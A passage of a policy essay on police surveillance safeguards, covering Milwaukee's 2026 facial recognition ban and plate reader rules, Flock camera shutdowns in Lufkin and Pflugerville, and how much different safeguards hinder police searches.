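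At a hearing on February 5, 2026, Milwaukee police chief Jeffrey Norman promised to use facial recognition only for leads in violent crimes and said that nothing would be obtained without a policy. A member of the city's Fire and Police Commission asked whether the borrowed searches were still going on, and an inspector answered that they were, as needed. The department had no written procedure for them. Holmes (2026) reports in *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it, for now* that the department had logged them only since 2024. Bree Spencer, the commission's vice chair, had not known that the searches continued and said her trust was "diminished". The commission could not stop them because state law had taken away its control over police policy. Norman banned them anyway the next day, and the department said in a statement that public trust was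 "far more valuable" than the tool.

So far this fits the argument well, but much of the opposition was to facial recognition itself. Eleven of the 15 council members had opposed it in May 2025, nine months before the inspector's answer. Every member of the public who spoke at the hearing opposed it, according to TMJ4's *MKE police chief outlines facial recognition limits as residents voice concerns* (2026), and one told the commission that guardrails "do not fix the core problem". Spencer said the community's opposition would have settled the matter for her even if the technology were excellent. Many speakers also feared what federal immigration agents might do with the data, which no city policy could fully control. People who attend a five-hour hearing are not a random sample of a city, but they were the ones the chief had to answer. A proper policy in 2023 might have spared the department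 an embarrassment, but the department might still have lost the tool.

In August 2026, a month after prosecutors charged the internal affairs detective, Milwaukee's mayor kept the city's plate readers but tightened the rules for using them. Hubbard and Selan (2026), in *Milwaukee residents weigh privacy, safety as mayor announces changes to police Flock camera policies*, report that only supervisors may now use the data, that searches must concern serious crimes, and that the city will stop sharing its data with other agencies. The plate readers had caused a worse scandal than facial recognition. One likely reason the city still kept them is that police relied on them every day, while they used facial recognition only occasionally, with help from neighboring agencies.

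Two Texas cities offer clearer support for City Journal's argument, because police there stopped using a tool they already had. In Lufkin, prosecutors accused an officer of running more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew, and the department disabled all its Flock cameras. Pflugerville covered its cameras after a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the data. Simple limits on access might have prevented both shutdowns. Both cases come from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against these cameras, and its list of scandals leaves out cities where weak rules have caused no trouble.

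The ban on facial recognition has probably not hindered Milwaukee's detectives much. Police are known to have used the technology in 18 investigations over two or three years, or six to nine a year, though records are poor and the true figure could be higher. The police union predicted that the ban would shift danger onto residents. Blake (2026) reported in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice system* that police were still not using the technology as of September, although cases that had involved it were still in the courts.

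### When safeguards leave a tool unused

Police who distrust safeguards make a serious argument that rules can effectively remove a tool without banning it. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises agencies and technology companies, told the Post that significant limits on plate readers could "chill the use of them altogether". The obvious example is Detroit, where police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025.

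Some of the people who wrote or oversee Detroit's rules are happy with the low number of searches. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer who worked on the Williams case, told BridgeDetroit that the stricter policies were having "the intended impact" and that the number should be zero. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police oversight board, called the low number a good thing and wanted the software kept as a last resort. A police chief who reads those remarks could reasonably suspect that proposed safeguards are really meant as a ban. It would help if advocates said openly whether they want safeguards or a ban.

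Safeguards differ a lot in how much they hinder legitimate police work. Typing a case number before a search takes a few seconds, and an officer with a real case already has the number. An outside audit happens after the search, so it delays nothing, though it costs money. Requiring evidence besides a match doesn't prevent any searches and delays only the arrest. Supervisor approval causes longer delays, because a patrol officer who needs a plate checked at 3 a.m. has to find a supervisor first. Limits on the type of crime rule out some searches completely.

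Milwaukee's new plate reader rules include both of the kinds that hinder police more, so the city could measure how much these rules hinder them. Its search logs should show how far searches have fallen since August, and its crime records should show whether police have solved fewer car thefts. The rules may have little effect on theft if alerts about stolen cars still go straight to patrol officers. But if a supervisor must now review the alerts first, a stolen car could be miles away before anyone looks for it.
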